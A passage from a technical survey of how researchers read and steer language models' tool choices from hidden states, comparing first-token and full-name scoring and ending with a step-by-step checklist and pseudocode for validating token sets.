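$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t \big(h_t(C) - \mu_t\big)$$

4. It converts the vector to the layer under study, by finding a vector there that has nearly the same effect on the final layer according to the J-lens.
5. It scores the candidate by how well its direction agrees with the original state $h_\ell$:

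$$G_C = m \; \mathrm{unit}\big(\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell v_C)\big) \cdot \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

Here "unit" rescales a vector to length one, and $m$ is the median length of the output directions, so phrases and single tokens can be ranked together. In the example, "black hole" ranks first.

The first step could produce the right phrase from the prompt without using the hidden state. The last step is meant to keep this from counting in the phrase's favour, since $G_C$ ignores how likely the model was to propose it. When Gong, Huang and Wang kept the candidates fixed and replaced only the hidden state with one from a paired prompt, the ranking shifted towards the paired prompt's concept.

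The experiment tested five models on 2,400 prompts of this kind. A prompt counted as a success if the right concept reached the top ten at any layer in a middle range. Concept Lens succeeded on 36.6% of prompts with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens, a variant that reads early layers better. Template Lens, an older method that compares states with a fixed list of concepts, succeeded on 21.7%.

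Much of the failure happens in the first step. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, the success rate rose to between 80% and 99%, depending on the model and lens. A tool list would also supply the candidates, so the method looks promising for tool choice. But the chosen tool would still have to rank above 14 others, and a place in the top ten doesn't guarantee that. The prompts also tested general concepts rather than tool names like get_stock_price.

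Another test checked whether a word's vector still identifies the word when its tokens change. The researchers split each of 500 single-token words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and built a vector from the pieces. In 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, the closest of the 500 original J-lens directions was the one for the same word. Using only the first piece's direction identified the right word in 29% to 58% of cases.

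Replacing one concept with another inside the model also brought the answer that fits the new concept into the top ten in 28% to 61% of trials, compared with under 5% for random directions. So the vectors affect what the model writes, which means the readings are more than plausible descriptions.

### A topic is not yet a choice

A request about the weather in Tokyo should produce a hidden state related to weather, whichever tool the model is about to call. The correct tool may therefore be readable from the state only because the state reflects the request.

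Wu and colleagues tested this with BGE-small, a small text encoder that turns a sentence into a vector. It received only the request, not the tool list or the language model's states. They averaged its vectors for each tool and classified new requests by their similarity to these averages, as they had with hidden states. On 150 BFCL requests, the encoder found the correct tool 81% of the time. Of the seven language models they read this way, only the base version of Llama 3.1 8B did better, at 82%. On MetaTool, a benchmark where the model chooses among ten similar tools, the encoder reached 75%, while the three instruction-tuned models' states gave 72%, 43% and 77%.

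The encoder can't choose a tool, so accuracy on these labels is no evidence that a hidden state contains a choice. Gemma 3 4B base wrote the correct call only 3% of the time, but the correct tool could be read from its hidden state 75% of the time, as one would expect if the state mostly described the request. At middle layers, the base model's tool vectors could also be used to read the tool from the instruction-tuned model's hidden state, with most of their usual accuracy.

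Mistaking the request's topic for the model's tool choice matters most when the model is about to make a mistake. If it is going to call `search` for a weather request, a reading that follows the topic will give `get_weather`, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the model has chosen the right tool.

### How far the replies go

To keep the topic constant, Wu and colleagues used conversations from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench in which every tool belongs to the same airline. They trained linear probes on the hidden state just before the tool name to predict the model's own next call from among five to nine tools. Accuracy ranged from 61% in Gemma 3 4B to 89% in Qwen 3 14B, at least 32 percentage points above always guessing the most common tool. They also replaced the tool names with labels from act_A to act_N, then reassigned the labels so that each tool's label changed.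 Probes trained under one assignment worked about equally well under the other, so they weren't relying on the names.

These tests rule out a broad topic such as air travel as the explanation, but not the details of the request. "Cancel my flight" and "book me a flight" share a topic, but a text encoder could still tell them apart.

Interventions are stronger evidence, because a text encoder's vector has no effect on what the model does. Adding the difference between two tool vectors changed the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of pairs across eight models, counting only calls with the complete tool name. Wu and colleagues also took the difference between the model's states for two requests and copied over only the part along the direction between the tool vectors. At the 29 layers where copying the whole difference had a clear effect, copying this part had 30% to 84% as much effect.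 Random directions of the same length had far less effect.

So the model uses the information that tool vectors pick up, but that information isn't necessarily a choice of tool. If a direction meant "this request is about news", adding it would also lead the model to call the news tool, because the model would choose a tool to fit the altered topic. Another weakness of the copying experiment is that it measured first-token scores, so it can't show whether the state separates get_weather from get_news.

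The direction is also sometimes too coarse to pick out a specific tool. Steering from send_email to send_message failed in all 12 trials across three models. In a list from ToolBench, a collection of real programming interfaces, three tools in each subject area began with the same token. A vector for the whole area produced the same successes and failures there as a vector for the specific tool. But Wu and colleagues made that edit at the last layer, where it can change only the first token, so the state could contain information about the specific tool that this test wouldn't reveal.

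The test that best separates topic from choice changes the tool list but not the request. For each of the 15 example requests, Wu and colleagues deleted the tool it called for and let the model pick another. They compared the hidden states before and after the deletion, using the vectors of the 14 remaining tools. Across three models, there were 35 cases where the model picked a replacement from the list. At the last layer, the state after the deletion pointed to the replacement in 22 of those cases, while the state before the deletion pointed to it in 7.

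Since the request was identical both times, its wording can't explain the difference. The state at the decision position must also reflect which tools are available, as a choice would. The test had only 35 cases, though, and in 13 of them the closest vector belonged to a tool the model didn't call.

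## What the evidence says where the three views disagree

The deletion test suggests that the hidden state sometimes reflects a choice among tools. Someone who prefers to read tokens can reply that the state may contain nothing about that choice except the first token the model is about to write. If so, comparing tool vectors is just an indirect way of reading that token, such as "get". The two views predict different results from editing the state at different layers. All three views also disagree about which reading gives the best warning of a wrong call.

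### Steering against raising the first token's score

Wu and colleagues compared two ways of steering a model's tool choice. One uses the difference between two tools' vectors, which they call the steering direction. The other uses the output direction of the target tool's first token, which directly raises that token's score at the last layer. If the steering direction worked only by raising that score, the output direction should switch at least as many tool calls.

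They used their list of 15 tools, which gives 210 ordered pairs. They built each vector from two requests and tested it on a third. For each pair, every direction had the same length. A trial succeeded only if the model wrote the target's complete name. They repeated the steering after subtracting the part of the direction that lies along the output directions of the 15 tools' first tokens and rescaling the rest to the original length. The table shows how many of the 210 pairs switched.

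| Model and layer | Steering direction | Target's output direction | Steering direction, output part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 20 | 92 | 2 | 91 |
| layer 33 (last) | 119 | 136 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 4B, layer 24 | 125 | 45 | 112 |
| layer 35 (last) | 150 | 165 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 53 | 6 | 52 |
| layer 31 (last) | 125 | 159 | 0 |

The last column comes from a separate run, in which the full steering direction gave slightly different counts. At the middle layers, 92% to 100% of the switches in that run still occurred after the removal. At the last layer, at most 2 of the 210 pairs still switched.

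The removed part is small at every layer. The cosine between the steering direction and the difference of the two tools' output directions is at most 0.10 at these middle layers and 0.25 at the last. The edit is therefore nearly the same vector after the removal, but it stops working at the last layer.

Wu and colleagues picked the middle layers because the steering direction had its largest advantage there. That choice could exaggerate the result, so they kept the same layers and tested on the other requests. The steering direction switched more pairs than the output direction in every comparison, with 36 to 108 pairs switched against 0 to 33. The 210 pairs reuse the same 15 requests and 15 tools, so small differences in the table mean little, though some differences are large, such as 92 pairs against 2.

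The advantage holds only in a narrow range of layers. At the earlier layers tested, every direction switched fewer than ten pairs. A stronger control, the target tool's output direction minus the original tool's, had the higher success rate by layer 23 in Gemma, 32 in Qwen and 22 in Llama.

These results show that middle-layer steering doesn't work by pushing the state along the output direction, but they don't show that the state contains more than the first token. A middle layer could represent "the next token is *translate*" along some other direction, which later layers turn into the output direction. At layer 28 of Qwen's base model, the logit lens does no better than guessing, which suggests that middle layers do use a different format.

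A fairer control would translate the output direction into the middle layer's format. The J-lens already provides a way to do this. Leaving aside the normalization weights, the direction for token $v$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$d_\ell(v) = J_\ell^\top w_v.$$

If steering with $d_\ell(v)$ switched as many calls as the tool vectors do, the first token could explain the middle-layer effect. The comparison by Wu and colleagues doesn't include this control.

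Their counts are slight evidence that middle-layer edits affect more than the first token. They repeated the experiment with new names that gave every tool a different first token. At Qwen's last layer, this raised the number of switches from 150 to 188, because the shared "get" had been blocking many of them. At layer 24, the number went from 125 to 123, so the shared token seems not to have blocked switches there. We would expect this if an edit at layer 24 could also influence what follows "get". But the new names increased switches at the middle layers of Gemma (92 to 108) and Llama (53 to 63), and the paper doesn't report switches between two get_ tools at these layers.

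### Concepts that share a first token

A more direct test compares things whose names begin with the same token. Gong, Huang and Wang did this with Concept Lens, their method for scoring whole phrases against a hidden state. They found 37 pairs of concepts that share a first token, and for each concept they used a prompt that implies it without naming it. They counted a pair as a success only if the implied concept scored higher than the other one against each prompt's hidden state.

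Concept Lens succeeded on 22 of the 37 pairs in Llama 3.1 8B, 26 in Gemma 3 12B, 19 in Qwen3 14B, 26 in Qwen3.6 27B and 25 in Llama 3.3 70B. The first token's direction succeeded on none, since it gives both concepts the same score. Random guessing in both comparisons would succeed on about nine.

Gong, Huang and Wang also averaged the directions of all the tokens in each name, which uses the later tokens but not their order. This succeeded on 18, 7 and 7 pairs in the three smaller models. When they shuffled the vectors so that each concept had the wrong one, the number of successes fell to between 4 and 6. Concept Lens therefore depends on the right vector for each concept, and in two of the three models, averaging the tokens' directions could not replace that vector.

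This is good evidence that a hidden state can contain more than the next token. In the "black hole" example, the model is about to write "event horizon", so a reading of "black hole" can't come from the upcoming token.

The evidence is thin for tool calls, though. Qwen3 14B succeeded on 19 of 37 pairs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 67%. The researchers also chose the layer for each model from earlier tests in which their method gave a clear signal. The two prompts in a pair describe different things, so with tools the request's topic alone could produce the same success.

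They also compared Concept Lens with a form of whole-name scoring, but only on prompts where the right concept was already among the model's own suggestions. They ranked that concept against the other suggestions and the entire vocabulary, using either the hidden state or the average log-probability of the phrase's tokens. The percentages show how often the right concept came first.

| Model | Hidden state | Whole-name probability |
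|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.9% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 24.3% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.1% | 24.7% |

The hidden state had an advantage in this comparison because its rank is the best from a wide range of layers (52 in Qwen3.6 27B), whereas the probability gives only one rank. With that many attempts, a lead of just over one percentage point in the last two models isn't evidence for either method. The large gaps in the first two models are harder to dismiss, but they may not apply to tool names. A concept that the model uses on the way to an answer is a natural target for the hidden state, while a tool name is text that the model is going to write.

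### Why the ToolBench result doesn't settle it

The ToolBench result seems to support the opposite conclusion, since vectors for a whole domain steered as well as vectors for specific tools. Wu and colleagues used 15 tools there, three in each of five domains. They built each domain vector by subtracting the mean vector of the original domain's three tools from the mean vector of the target domain's three.

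| Model | Right domain, specific vectors | Right domain, averages | Right tool, both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 29 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 8 of 30 |

When Wu and colleagues steered between two tools in the same domain, none of the 30 pairs switched in any model. The model's text was identical in 88 of the 90 comparisons. Wu and colleagues concluded that on this list "the direction carries the domain, not the API".

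The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because a last-layer edit can't separate tools that share a first token. If both methods make the model write "finance", greedy decoding must complete the same name both times, even if the specific vector contains a perfect description of the target tool.

The counts fit this explanation. If the model reaches the right domain and then picks among that domain's three tools without regard to the target, it should pick the target about a third of the time. A third of 29, 30 and 25 is roughly 10, 10 and 8, close to the 12, 11 and 8 in the table.

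Steering within a domain works when most of the tool names begin differently. The airline tools in τ-bench include several for booking, cancelling and updating flights. Across 25 pairs of airline-specific tools, steering produced the target's complete name in 52% of pairs in Gemma 3 4B and 44% in Qwen 3 4B. These rates may be somewhat high because the vectors were built partly from the test requests. But if the vectors encoded only the domain, steering from one airline tool to another should have failed. Since this was also a last-layer edit, the results still fit the view that the state contains only the next token.

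### An experiment that would separate token from topic

On the ToolBench list, a tool's domain and the first token of its name always change together. An experiment can separate them by renaming the tools, so that some tools in the same domain have different first tokens and some tools in different domains share one. The descriptions, parameters and requests stay the same.

The researcher then steers at a middle layer, where an edit can affect the whole name, and counts only complete names. The three possible accounts of what the state contains predict different results:

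| Pair of tools | Only the next token | Only the domain | The specific tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| rebook_flight and cancel_flight | switches | doesn't switch | switches |
| flight_rebook and flight_cancel | doesn't switch | doesn't switch | switches |
| weather_lookup and translate_text | switches | switches | switches |
| get_weather and get_translation | doesn't switch | switches | switches |

The token and domain accounts predict opposite results in the first and last rows, so those rows can distinguish between them. The names in the table are only illustrations, and the researcher would have to check how each model's tokenizer splits them.

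Making the same edits at the last layer would check the method. These edits can't switch between two tools with the same first token, so an apparent success would point to a mistake in the scoring. Wu and colleagues' results pass this check. With the names tool_00 to tool_14, last-layer steering switched at most 2 of 210 pairs in seven models, compared with 187 to 209 with readable names.

They also shuffled the readable names among the tools, so names no longer matched what the tools did. In five of the seven models, steering produced the name printed in the list for a tool rather than the name a reader would expect it to have. Rotating names among the tools in the new experiment would keep the wording of any one name from deciding the result.

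If steering fails with flight_rebook and flight_cancel, the researcher should repeat the edit at the position of "flight", in case the model chooses between them only there. The number of pairs also matters, because if none of 30 pairs switches, the true success rate could still be as high as 11%.

Even a switch in all four rows wouldn't prove that the state contains a choice, since the vector could still describe the request. To rule this out, the researcher would need to use requests that fit two tools equally well and predict which tool the model picks when only the tool list changes.

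### Which reading predicts a wrong call

For a developer who wants to stop bad calls, the useful reading is the one that gives the best warning, whatever the state contains. Wu and colleagues compared four warning signals on BFCL:

- the tool-vector gap, which is the difference between the request's two highest cosine similarities
- the first-token margin between the two best candidates
- the full-name margin, which is the difference between the two highest full-name scores
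- the log-probability of the name the model wrote

A low value means a higher risk of error. The test used 500 requests per model and left out answers with no recognizable tool name, so an error here means the model named the wrong tool.

Each signal's AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong call looks riskier than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemma 3 4B made 20 wrong calls and 475 correct ones, which gives 9,500 pairs. An AUROC of 0.76 means the wrong call looked riskier in about 7,220 of them.

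The results are below, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Wrong calls | Tool-vector gap | First-token margin | Full-name margin | Generated name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20 of 495 | 0.76 (0.65–0.84) | 0.56 (0.47–0.64) | 0.83 (0.75–0.90) | 0.48 (0.36–0.60) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13 of 496 | 0.78 (0.64–0.90) | 0.61 (0.49–0.69) | 0.88 (0.74–0.96) | 0.61 (0.40–0.82) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 61 of 455 | 0.61 (0.54–0.69) | 0.56 (0.48–0.63) | 0.54 (0.47–0.62) | 0.56 (0.48–0.64) |
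| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 469 | 0.78 (0.71–0.85) | 0.56 (0.45–0.67) | 0.76 (0.65–0.87) | 0.67 (0.50–0.82) |

The first-token margin predicts errors poorly in every model. The tool-vector gap is clearly better in three of the four, and in Qwen the difference could be chance. The full-name margin scores higher than the gap in both Gemma models and lower in the other two, but none of these differences is statistically clear. Each model made only 13 to 61 errors, so a few different errors could change which of the two scores higher.

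Shared first tokens may explain part of the first-token margin's weakness. BFCL includes a group of three tools, Movies_1_BuyMovieTickets, Movies_1_FindMovies and Movies_3_FindMovies. Because their names share a first token, only a full-name margin can reveal a possible mix-up among them. The rise from 0.56 to 0.83 in Gemma 3 4B would fit this explanation, since both margins come from the model's token probabilities. But the paper doesn't report how many errors involved tools with a shared first token.

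The gap's success at predicting errors doesn't show that the state contains a choice either. A request that could fit two tools will be close to both vectors, and its ambiguity alone makes the model more likely to get it wrong. The gap between similarities from a text encoder might also predict these errors, but Wu and colleagues' error comparison doesn't include a text encoder.

### What the warnings cost

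The gap, the first-token margin and the full-name margin are all available before the model writes anything. Wu and colleagues timed them on lists of four tools with short prompts. Processing the prompt took 55 to 158 milliseconds, depending on the model's size. After that, the gap took about 0.05 milliseconds and the first-token margin 0.06 to 0.08. The full-name margin took 138 to 446 milliseconds, or 2.5 to 2.8 times as long as processing the prompt. This ratio would probably be smaller for long prompts if the software reuses the stored states, which it couldn't do for the two Gemma models in this test. The generated name's log-probability takes no extra computation, but it is available only once the name is complete.

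The faster method has requirements that these timings leave out. Someone has to collect example requests for every tool and label them with the right answer, and the software needs access to the model's hidden states. The method needs only 10 to 16 kilobytes of storage per tool. Full-name scoring needs no examples and works on a new tool immediately.

Errors are rare, so even a good ranking produces many false alarms. Holding back the 30% of Gemma 3 4B's calls with the smallest gaps would catch 15 of the 20 errors, along with more than 130 correct calls. For Qwen 3 4B, the same rule would catch only 43% of the errors, and 11% of the remaining calls would be wrong.

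Replacing the model's call with the tool-vector reading is riskier than holding the call back. Wu and colleagues overrode the model on 20 airline tasks from τ-bench whenever the last-layer reading pointed to a different tool. Across five models, the change in the share of tasks completed ranged from −30 to +5 percentage points. With so few tasks, none of the changes was statistically significant, but the results give no reason to trust the reading over the model.

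### Other studies of wrong calls

In other tests, token probabilities detected tool errors better than the hidden state did. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) compared a probe on the hidden state with several measures of uncertainty, both in ordinary conditions and under attacks such as prompt injection, which hides instructions in text the model reads. One measure was the entropy of the call's tokens, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In Qwen2.5 7B, entropy reached an AUROC of 0.782 and the probe reached 0.575. Entropy and the average log-probability of the call's tokens both beat the probe in all four conditions.

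This contradicts Wu and colleagues less directly than it seems to. A trained probe is a different measure from the gap between two tool vectors, and the token measures cover the whole call, including the arguments, while Wu and colleagues scored only the name. Entropy over the whole call can be computed only after the model has written it, so it can be used to stop a call before the software runs it but not to give a warning before generation.

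Studies also differ in what they count as an error. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) trains probes on 18 models with BFCL requests and puts all kinds of errors in one class, including unparseable output, arguments of the wrong type and missing parameters. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) reads the last layer while the model writes the call, and its definition of an error covers invented tools, unsuitable tools and invalid arguments. A probe could do well on either task by detecting bad arguments, even if it couldn't distinguish get_weather from get_news. To compare the three views on tool choice, a study would have to count wrong tool names separately and report how many of them share a first token with the right one.

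## How to check a token set before reading a decision from it

A researcher can find most problems with a set of first tokens before the experiment starts. The seven steps below begin with the tokenizer alone, then use the model's next-token probabilities, and end with tool calls the model writes. Some providers don't release those probabilities, which is why Montero-Porras and colleagues left Claude and Gemini out of their study. For such models, a researcher can do only the last two steps, using repeated calls instead of probabilities.

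### 1. Tokenize every name in its place

When the prompt, the tool name and the closing quotation mark are tokenized as one text, the result should begin with exactly the tokens of the prompt alone. If it doesn't, the tokenizer has merged the end of the prompt with the start of the name, and the model will give that name too little probability.

*Are you going to finish that?* shows how large this loss can be. When a prompt ends in "natural language processin", a small Llama 3.2 model gives the letter "g" a probability of only 0.002, because it has learned "processing" as a single token. JSON, the format of many tool calls, is full of punctuation that can merge in the same way. The paper found that in six programming languages, the right edge of a punctuation mark falls inside a longer token 50% to 68% of the time with six tokenizers but 16% to 33% with Gemma's, so a name that passes with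 one model can fail with another.

If a name fails, the fix is to end the prompt one token earlier and score the merged token as part of every name. Token healing automates this but gave mixed results in the paper's copying task. A method that follows every token sequence compatible with the prompt reached 100% accuracy.

The prompt must match the real one exactly, including its punctuation. Wu and colleagues used a template that opens the call with two braces instead of one. When they repeated a steering run with a single brace, the number of successful switches changed by −3 to +9 out of 210, depending on the model.

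### 2. List the collisions

The check is to group the candidates by first token. Any group with more than one tool is a collision, even if the experiment reads only one of those tools.

The groups also determine how well guessing would do under the prefix rule, which counts a call as correct when its first token matches. If the list has $K$ tools and $n_g$ of them begin with token $g$, a tool picked at random matches a randomly chosen target's first token with probability

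$$\sum_g \left(\frac{n_g}{K}\right)^2$$

For Wu and colleagues' 15 tools, four of which begin with "get", this gives 12%, compared with 7% for the full name. On their ToolBench list, which has five groups of three tools, it gives 20%.

Then check whether any tool name is the beginning of another, as search is of search_orders. Compare the names as text rather than as tokens, because the tokenizer may split the longer name so that it doesn't start with the shorter name's tokens.

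If the list has collisions, the options are to score whole names or, if the experiment allows it, to rename the tools. Adding a tool or changing the model requires repeating this step.

### 3. Collect the spellings that count

List the spellings that the software accepts for each tool, and add their probabilities, not their logits. If "search" has a probability of 0.30 and "Search" has 0.05, the option has 0.35. Adding log-probabilities would multiply the two and give 0.015, so a second accepted spelling would make the tool look *less* likely. Adding raw logits has the same fault and also depends on an arbitrary constant. When each spelling is a single token, the correct combined logit is

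$$z = \log\left(e^{z_1} + e^{z_2}\right)$$

A search can find spellings that nobody thought of. The algorithm in *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (2025) starts from the prompt, follows the likely next tokens for several steps, and adds a path's probability to a label when the generated text ends with that label. It drops paths whose probability falls below one in ten million.

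Unusual token splits of the same spelling usually matter much less. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) measured the effect of preventing a model from choosing next tokens that would make the sequence invalid for its tokenizer. In OLMo 2 1B, the average log-probability of text changed by about 0.0003 per byte, or roughly 0.003 for a name of 11 characters.

The probability that the name ends is also a sum, taken over every token that begins with the closing quotation mark. Semin and colleagues' constrained decoder accepts even tokens in which a comma and a line break follow the mark.

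### 4. Measure coverage

To check a token set, we add up the full-name probabilities of all the candidates. If the total is low, we look at the most probable outputs outside the set. If one is a missed spelling, we add it to the set. If it is an invented tool, we keep it as a separate outcome. If it is an ordinary sentence, we fix the prompt's format.

Montero-Porras and colleagues require coverage of at least 0.90. That is a reasonable default, but the coverage a researcher needs depends on the question. Identifying the leading candidate only requires the uncovered probability to be smaller than the lead, so a lead of 0.40 needs coverage above 0.60, and a lead of 0.05 needs coverage above 0.95. Estimating the size of the contrast is harder, because a small missed probability can be a large fraction of an unlikely tool's total.

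### 5. Measure what follows each first token

A token set can be checked by computing, for each first token, the share of its probability that leads to the named tool. This share is the full name's probability divided by the first token's probability. It can be verified by adding the first token to the prompt, letting the model finish the name many times, and counting how often it writes the named tool.

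If the share is $q$, the first token overstates the tool's log-probability by $-\log q$, so a researcher who can tolerate an error of $\varepsilon$ needs

$$q \ge e^{-\varepsilon}$$

For an error of at most 0.1, $q$ must be at least 0.905. If $q$ is lower, the full-name score is the one to use. When two tools have the same first token, the contrast that shows which one the model will call is the one after that token.

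Researchers need to measure $q$ separately for each request and each experimental condition. In Wu and colleagues' unsteered runs, whenever a request for a get_ tool produced "get", the right ending followed. But when they steered the models towards a target tool, the eight larger models wrote the complete target name in only 11% to 20% of trials with get_ targets, compared with 71% to 99% for targets whose first token was unique. Measuring $q$ only on the unsteered requests would have badly overestimated how often "get" led to the target under steering.

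### 6. Compare the reading with the calls the model writes

To check a token set, you can let the model write its calls under the settings that matter for the question and match the complete tool names. Earlier research on multiple-choice questions supports this check. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token readings badly misrepresented the written answers of instruction-tuned models. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more robust than first-token answers to changes in the prompt, except in a Mistral model, the only one where the two kinds of answer agreed. Putting the opening of the call in the prompt prevents introductory sentences, but tool names can still share a first token.

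Wu and colleagues matched the same steered outputs for tools from τ-bench in two ways, by first token and by full name. Each percentage is the share of 30 tool pairs where the output matched the target.

| Model | Airline, first token | Airline, full name | Retail, first token | Retail, full name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 77% | 57% | 50% | 10% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 83% | 77% | 73% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 60% | 100% | 57% |

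The gap between first-token and full-name scores can also grow as the tool list gets longer. In a looser test with templated requests, the same three models' first-token scores stayed at 90–100% with 150 tools, but their full-name scores fell from 63–75% with 15 tools to 20–25% with 150.

A matching rule that checks only the first five characters accepts send_email when the target is send_message. A rule that looks for the name anywhere in the output can count an ordinary mention of the tool as a call. The model also needs enough tokens to finish the longest name.

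With greedy decoding, one call per request is enough. It should match the name formed by taking the most probable token at each step, which may not be the name with the highest full-name score. With sampling, the call frequencies should match the full-name probabilities, apart from chance variation. If the temperature is not 1, the calculation must apply it at every token before multiplying. It must also reproduce any filter that removes unlikely tokens. If the frequencies still disagree with the probabilities, the likely causes are a missed spelling, a wrong closing token or a prompt that differs between the two runs.

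### 7. Rename the tools and shuffle the list

A reading can pass every earlier step and still reflect a tool's place in the list. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) offered models two tools with identical listings. Two of the models chose the first-listed tool 72 percentage points more often than the second. When one listing praised a tool whose limit was too small for the request, one of these models strongly favoured the second-listed tool instead. A correction for position estimated on one set of listings may therefore be wrong for another.

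Order matters less when the request clearly fits one tool. Wu and colleagues put their 15 tools in five orders and found no consistent preference for the start or the end of the list. In the instruction-tuned models of 4 billion parameters or more, accuracy stayed near 100% at almost every position. *Advertising to Agents* likewise found that order mattered most when the listings gave the model no other basis for choosing, so shuffling is most important for ambiguous requests.

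A full set of random orders is rarely necessary. *BiasBusters* (2025) ran each query five times on groups of five interchangeable tools, rotating the list by one place each time so that every tool appeared once in every position.

For the renaming check, the researcher picks names that change which tools share a first token, then repeats the first five steps because the new names have new tokens. Names like tool_07 don't work because they give every tool the same first token. If the reading changes but the written calls don't, the reading depended on the tokens. If both change, the new names have changed the model's choice, and the researcher should limit the conclusion to the names tested.

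### The first five steps in pseudocode

The code below handles one request. `P(v | text)` is the model's probability for token `v` after `text`.

```
base = tokenize(prompt)

for each tool, for each spelling the software accepts:
    full = tokenize(prompt + spelling + closing quote)
    stop if full does not begin with base                  # step 1
    stop if the closing quote shares a token with the name
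    path[spelling] = tokens of the name in full

list first tokens that belong to more than one tool        # step 2
list names that are the beginning of another tool's name

for each spelling:                                         # step 3
    p   = product of P(token | base + earlier tokens),
          over the tokens in path[spelling]
    end = sum of P(v | base + path[spelling]),
          over all tokens v that begin with a closing quote
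    prob[spelling] = p * end
for each tool:
    prob[tool] = sum of prob[spelling] over its spellings

coverage = sum of prob[tool] over all tools                # step 4

for each tool, for each first token g of its spellings:    # step 5
    q = (sum of prob[spelling] over its spellings
         that begin with g) / P(g | base)
```

Suppose an online shop's assistant has four tools: refund, refund_status, search and escalate. The software ignores capitals, and the only capitalized spelling with noticeable probability is "Search". At the decision position, the model gives "refund" 0.50, "search" 0.30, "esc" 0.08 and "Search" 0.05, which leaves 0.07 for everything else.

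Step 1 shows no merged tokens. Step 2 shows that refund_status begins with refund and that the two names share a first token.

For step 3, suppose the token "refund" is followed by a bare quotation mark with probability 0.15, by a quotation mark joined to a comma with probability 0.25, by "_status" with probability 0.50, and by something else with probability 0.10. Both kinds of quotation mark end the name, so we multiply the 0.50 probability of the token "refund" by their sum, which gives the refund tool 0.50 × (0.15 + 0.25) = 0.20. Suppose also that the name ends after "search" 90% of the time and that the other names always end as expected.

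| Spelling | First token | First token's probability | Full-name probability | Share $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | refund | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| refund_status | refund | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| search | search | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Search | Search | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| escalate | esc | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

The two spellings of search add up to 0.32, so coverage in step 4 is 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.85. Adding up the first tokens instead would give 0.93, which passes the 0.90 threshold. The extra 0.08 is the probability of unlisted names such as refund_order and search_orders.

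In step 5, "refund" fails for both of its tools if the largest acceptable error is 0.1, and "search" narrowly fails with an error of 0.105. The contrast between refund and search is $\ln(0.50/0.30) = +0.51$ for first tokens but $\ln(0.20/0.32) = -0.47$ for full names. The researcher should use the full names here. Search leads refund_status by only 0.07, which is less than the uncovered 0.15, so the accepted spellings of refund_status are also worth checking for omissions.

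In step 6, the assistant would call refund_status under greedy decoding, but would call search most often when sampling at a temperature of 1. A hundred samples wouldn't show this reliably, because the difference between 32% and 25% is smaller than its standard error of 7.5 percentage points. With about 460 samples, the difference would be twice its standard error.

### Two published examples

Montero-Porras and colleagues studied how much a pre-filled number affects a model's choice of an amount from 0 to 30. Some tokenizers split two-digit numbers, so the researchers rebuilt them from their digits:

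$$P(\text{“23”}) = P(\text{“2”}) \cdot P(\text{“3”} \mid \text{“2”})$$

One implementation counted a single digit as an answer only if the output ended after it. The code detected from each response whether the tokenizer had split the number, instead of relying on a list of models.

The providers returned only the five most probable tokens at each position, so coverage was the total probability of the valid answers among those five. When the researchers excluded cases with coverage below 0.90, they did not fill in the missing values. In the remaining cases, an answer outside the top five could have had a probability of at most 0.10. This is small compared with the main effect in one of their two games, where the probability of the pre-filled number rose by 0.42 to 0.70 on average, depending on the wording.

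However, the threshold can remove the cases in which the model is most undecided. If a model spread its probability evenly over 31 one-token numbers, the top five would cover only 16%, even though every answer was valid. For GPT-5.4 nano, one average in that game includes only two of the five values it was meant to cover. The paper lists failed calls, missing baselines and low coverage as the possible reasons for such gaps but doesn't separate them, so a reader can't tell how many cases the threshold removed.

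De Lima and colleagues scored every token of their two labels, SUPPORTS (which begins with the token "S") and REFUTES. They also checked that the scored text began with one of the two words, and stopped where the word ended. Their formula has no factor for the end of the word, but the omission is harmless because hardly any longer word begins with either label.

They also saved the first-token probabilities for audit, because the most likely first token sometimes pointed to one label while the full score favoured the other. They describe these cases as rare, so the first token alone would usually have picked the same label, but this doesn't show that it would have given the right probability.

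The probability mattered in this experiment because each model judged 100 claims in a row, and one scoring scheme added up the log-probability of the correct label. If SUPPORTS had only 90% of the probability of "S", reading only the first token would have overstated the log-probability by 0.105 for every claim where SUPPORTS was correct. The largest difference between the average scores of the baseline and an altered model was about 0.19 per claim. The error would cancel in that comparison only if SUPPORTS had the same share of the probability of "S" in both models.

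### What the checks can't establish

High coverage doesn't show that a fragment belongs to one tool. Only step 5 can reveal that.

Agreement with the model's calls at the output doesn't validate a logit-lens reading at an earlier layer. When Wu and colleagues tried the lens on Qwen 3 4B's base model, it worked at the last layer but not at layer 28. The candidates and their first tokens were the same at both layers, so no check of the token set could have predicted the failure. Using the lens at layer 28 requires comparing its readings there with the model's later calls. Showing that the model uses the information the lens reads also requires an intervention at that layer.

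The checks also apply only to the prompts and conditions tested, including any part of the call that the prompt supplies.

### What a paper should report

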